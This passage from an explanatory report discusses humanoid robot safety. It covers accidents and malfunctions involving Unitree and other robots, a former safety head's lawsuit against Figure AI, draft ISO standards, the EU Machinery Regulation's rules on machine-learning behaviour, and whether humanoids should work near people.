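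The same report describes an accident in Chengdu in February 2026 that looks more like a failure of control, though the report gives no technical cause. A humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, who was bruised. A barrier would probably have prevented or reduced the harm in all three cases, even though the causes seem to differ.

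Engineers have had accidents too. In one test, a G1 that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer, according to OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025). A robot that copies motions accurately can still hit someone if it doesn't check whether anyone is in the way. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025) describes a larger Unitree robot, the H1, that thrashed while hanging from a crane. The crane collapsed, and the robot narrowly missed the technicians. The entry, a short AI-written summary, doesn't identify the cause, but a balance controller could make a robot thrash if it had no ground to push against.

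In August 2026, a robot in Beijing failed to stop in time during a practice run for the World Humanoid Robot Games. It ran past the finish line at full speed, hit a padded wall, staggered backwards and fell in a shower of sparks. Landymore (2026), in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen*, couldn't independently confirm the video, though footage from several angles suggests it is real. Another video showed a Unitree robot running into an electrical box after a training run. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but a 70-kilogram robot running at 6 metres per second carries 1,260 joules, more than twice the energy it would release by falling over.

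Manufacturers are also making humanoids stronger. Unitree's H2-X can kick in a car door and lift the front of a vehicle, according to the company's own video. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that the robot failed a side flip and lost part of a leg the day after its unveiling in October 2026. Unitree hadn't commented when the article appeared.

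Reports of humanoids injuring factory workers are hard to find. A widely shared story about a robot at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, involved an industrial robot, not a humanoid. The robot pinned an engineer against a surface and drew blood, and he got free after a colleague pressed the emergency stop, according to Fortune (2023). The scarcity of reports is only weak evidence that humanoids are safe, because few work in factories and many of those are behind barriers.

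### The lawsuit against Figure AI

The most detailed public allegations about a humanoid's strength come from Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, which tested its robots in the 30 homes. He sued the company for wrongful dismissal in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. *Engineer says he was fired after warning* (Ngo, 2025) reports his claim that he told the chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots could fracture a human skull. Gruendel says a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door.

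Gruendel also alleges that Figure "gutted" a safety plan that had helped win over investors, and that it dismissed him in September 2025, days after he made a safety complaint. A company spokesperson said Figure had dismissed him for poor performance and would refute the allegations in court. Later news reports don't appear to mention a ruling or a settlement.

The claim about skulls is physically plausible. Mike Kalil's *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, a blog post about the filing, attributes the claim to impact tests on the Figure 02 robot. In the German crash-test group's simulations, a robot that was heavy compared with a head could break most bones of the face and skull at 1 metre per second or less. Many ordinary industrial arms could therefore fracture a skull. To assess the risk in a home, we would need to know how fast Figure's robots move near people and whether an independent safety function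 limits that speed.

The gash is harder to interpret, because the phrase could mean that it was a quarter of an inch long or a quarter of an inch deep, and because a sharp edge can cut thin sheet steel with far less force than a blunt hand would need. If the account is true, the robot made a forceful motion that nobody intended, which matters more than the details of the gash.

### What the rules cover

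ISO is drafting a standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay upright. It is still a committee draft, so national standards bodies are commenting on it, and it needs further rounds of review before publication. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

The standard should fill a gap in existing ones. MTA, a British trade association for manufacturing technology, published the proposal for it in 2025. According to the proposal, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites. IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional association, similarly concluded in a report on humanoids that most robot standards assume machines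 that are fixed in place or stable without active control.

The new standard wouldn't have applied to the accidents in Urumqi, Xiangyang or Chengdu, because it covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public and leaves out robots that travel solely under an operator's control. A revised ISO 13482 is closer to completion, and ISO lists it as a final draft. It covers personal and commercial service robots and includes conditions for physical contact with people. It may help manufacturers of robots for public places, but a standard has little effect at a shopping centre unless a law, an insurer or a contract requires it.

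China's robot shows depend heavily on voluntary precautions. A manager at an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry has no common rule on how far away spectators should stand or whether operators need a licence. Market researchers quoted in the same report expect China's robot rental market to grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to over 10 billion in 2026, so inexperienced operators may become more common. Experts there have called for safety assessments before robots enter public places, and for mandatory accident reports.

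The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to apply from January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006. It covers machinery in general, so manufacturers of humanoids can't wait for the ISO standard before complying. European standards bodies began adopting the ISO draft in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), the Serbian version of the project, lists the Machinery Regulation as the related law. If the EU officially recognises the finished standard, manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers.

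The regulation has specific rules for "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning behaviour that changes through machine learning. A machine that behaves this way must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety decisions of software-based safety systems. An outside body must assess machine learning of this kind if it performs a safety function.

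For a fixed arm, a manufacturer can often avoid this assessment by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. That separation is difficult in a humanoid. If its safe state is standing upright and a neural network keeps it balanced, the network arguably performs a safety function. The manufacturer could reply that the network no longer evolves because engineers fixed its weights after training. The wording does not settle this dispute, and the answer will affect how much outside scrutiny humanoids receive.

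### Should humanoids work among people yet?

The case for keeping robots and people apart also comes from within the industry. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the company gave Digit a controlled stop and a control pendant, but decided that these weren't enough to guarantee people's safety. Every Digit it has deployed therefore works behind physical barriers when its motion or stability poses a risk to employees. Agility intends its next model to share a space with people, but at a safe distance.

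Melonee Wise, a robotics executive, argues that humanoids can spread quickly to new markets "only if they are cooperatively safe". According to Tech Briefs, she says the safety methods used for warehouse vehicles don't simply carry over to humanoids. Those vehicles protect people mainly by avoiding contact with anything, whereas a humanoid has to touch things to do its job and keep its balance while it does.

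Waiting also has drawbacks, because workers keep straining their backs and engineers learn less about real floors and real people than they would from trials. A committee can't write good limits without data on how humanoids fail. On this view, light robots with padding and joints that yield under pressure are acceptable now if trained staff supervise them, much as factories let people work beside small robot arms that run at limited speed and force.

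This argument applies better to slow contact than to falls. Yielding joints limit how hard a robot can push, but gravity supplies the energy of a fall. If a 32-kilogram robot like the G1 falls and its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, it releases about 190 joules. That is a third of the 70-kilogram robot's energy, but six times what the light industrial arm carries at 2 metres per second. Padding can spread the blow, and a lower, slower robot hits less hard.

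Supervision helps mainly by keeping people at a distance. The park manager in China sensibly assigns an operator and a safety attendant to every show, forbids large, fast movements while a robot interacts with children, and has staff move spectators back before big moves. But a foot moving at 4 metres per second covers a metre in a quarter of a second, so an attendant who waits for something to go wrong will usually press the stop button too late. An operator's mistake can also help cause an accident, as it did in Xiangyang.

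The case for separating people from robots is much stronger for heavy walking robots and for any show with kicks, because a barrier costs little and nobody can yet reliably estimate how often these robots will fail to stop while keeping their balance. Supervised trials with light, slow robots are easier to defend if the people nearby are adults who understand and have accepted the risk, rather than children or passers-by who haven't agreed to it. Many jobs also don't need legs. A robot with two arms on a wide, heavy wheeled base can work at the same benches and stays upright when its power is cut, although its arms still need brakes and its load may still fall.
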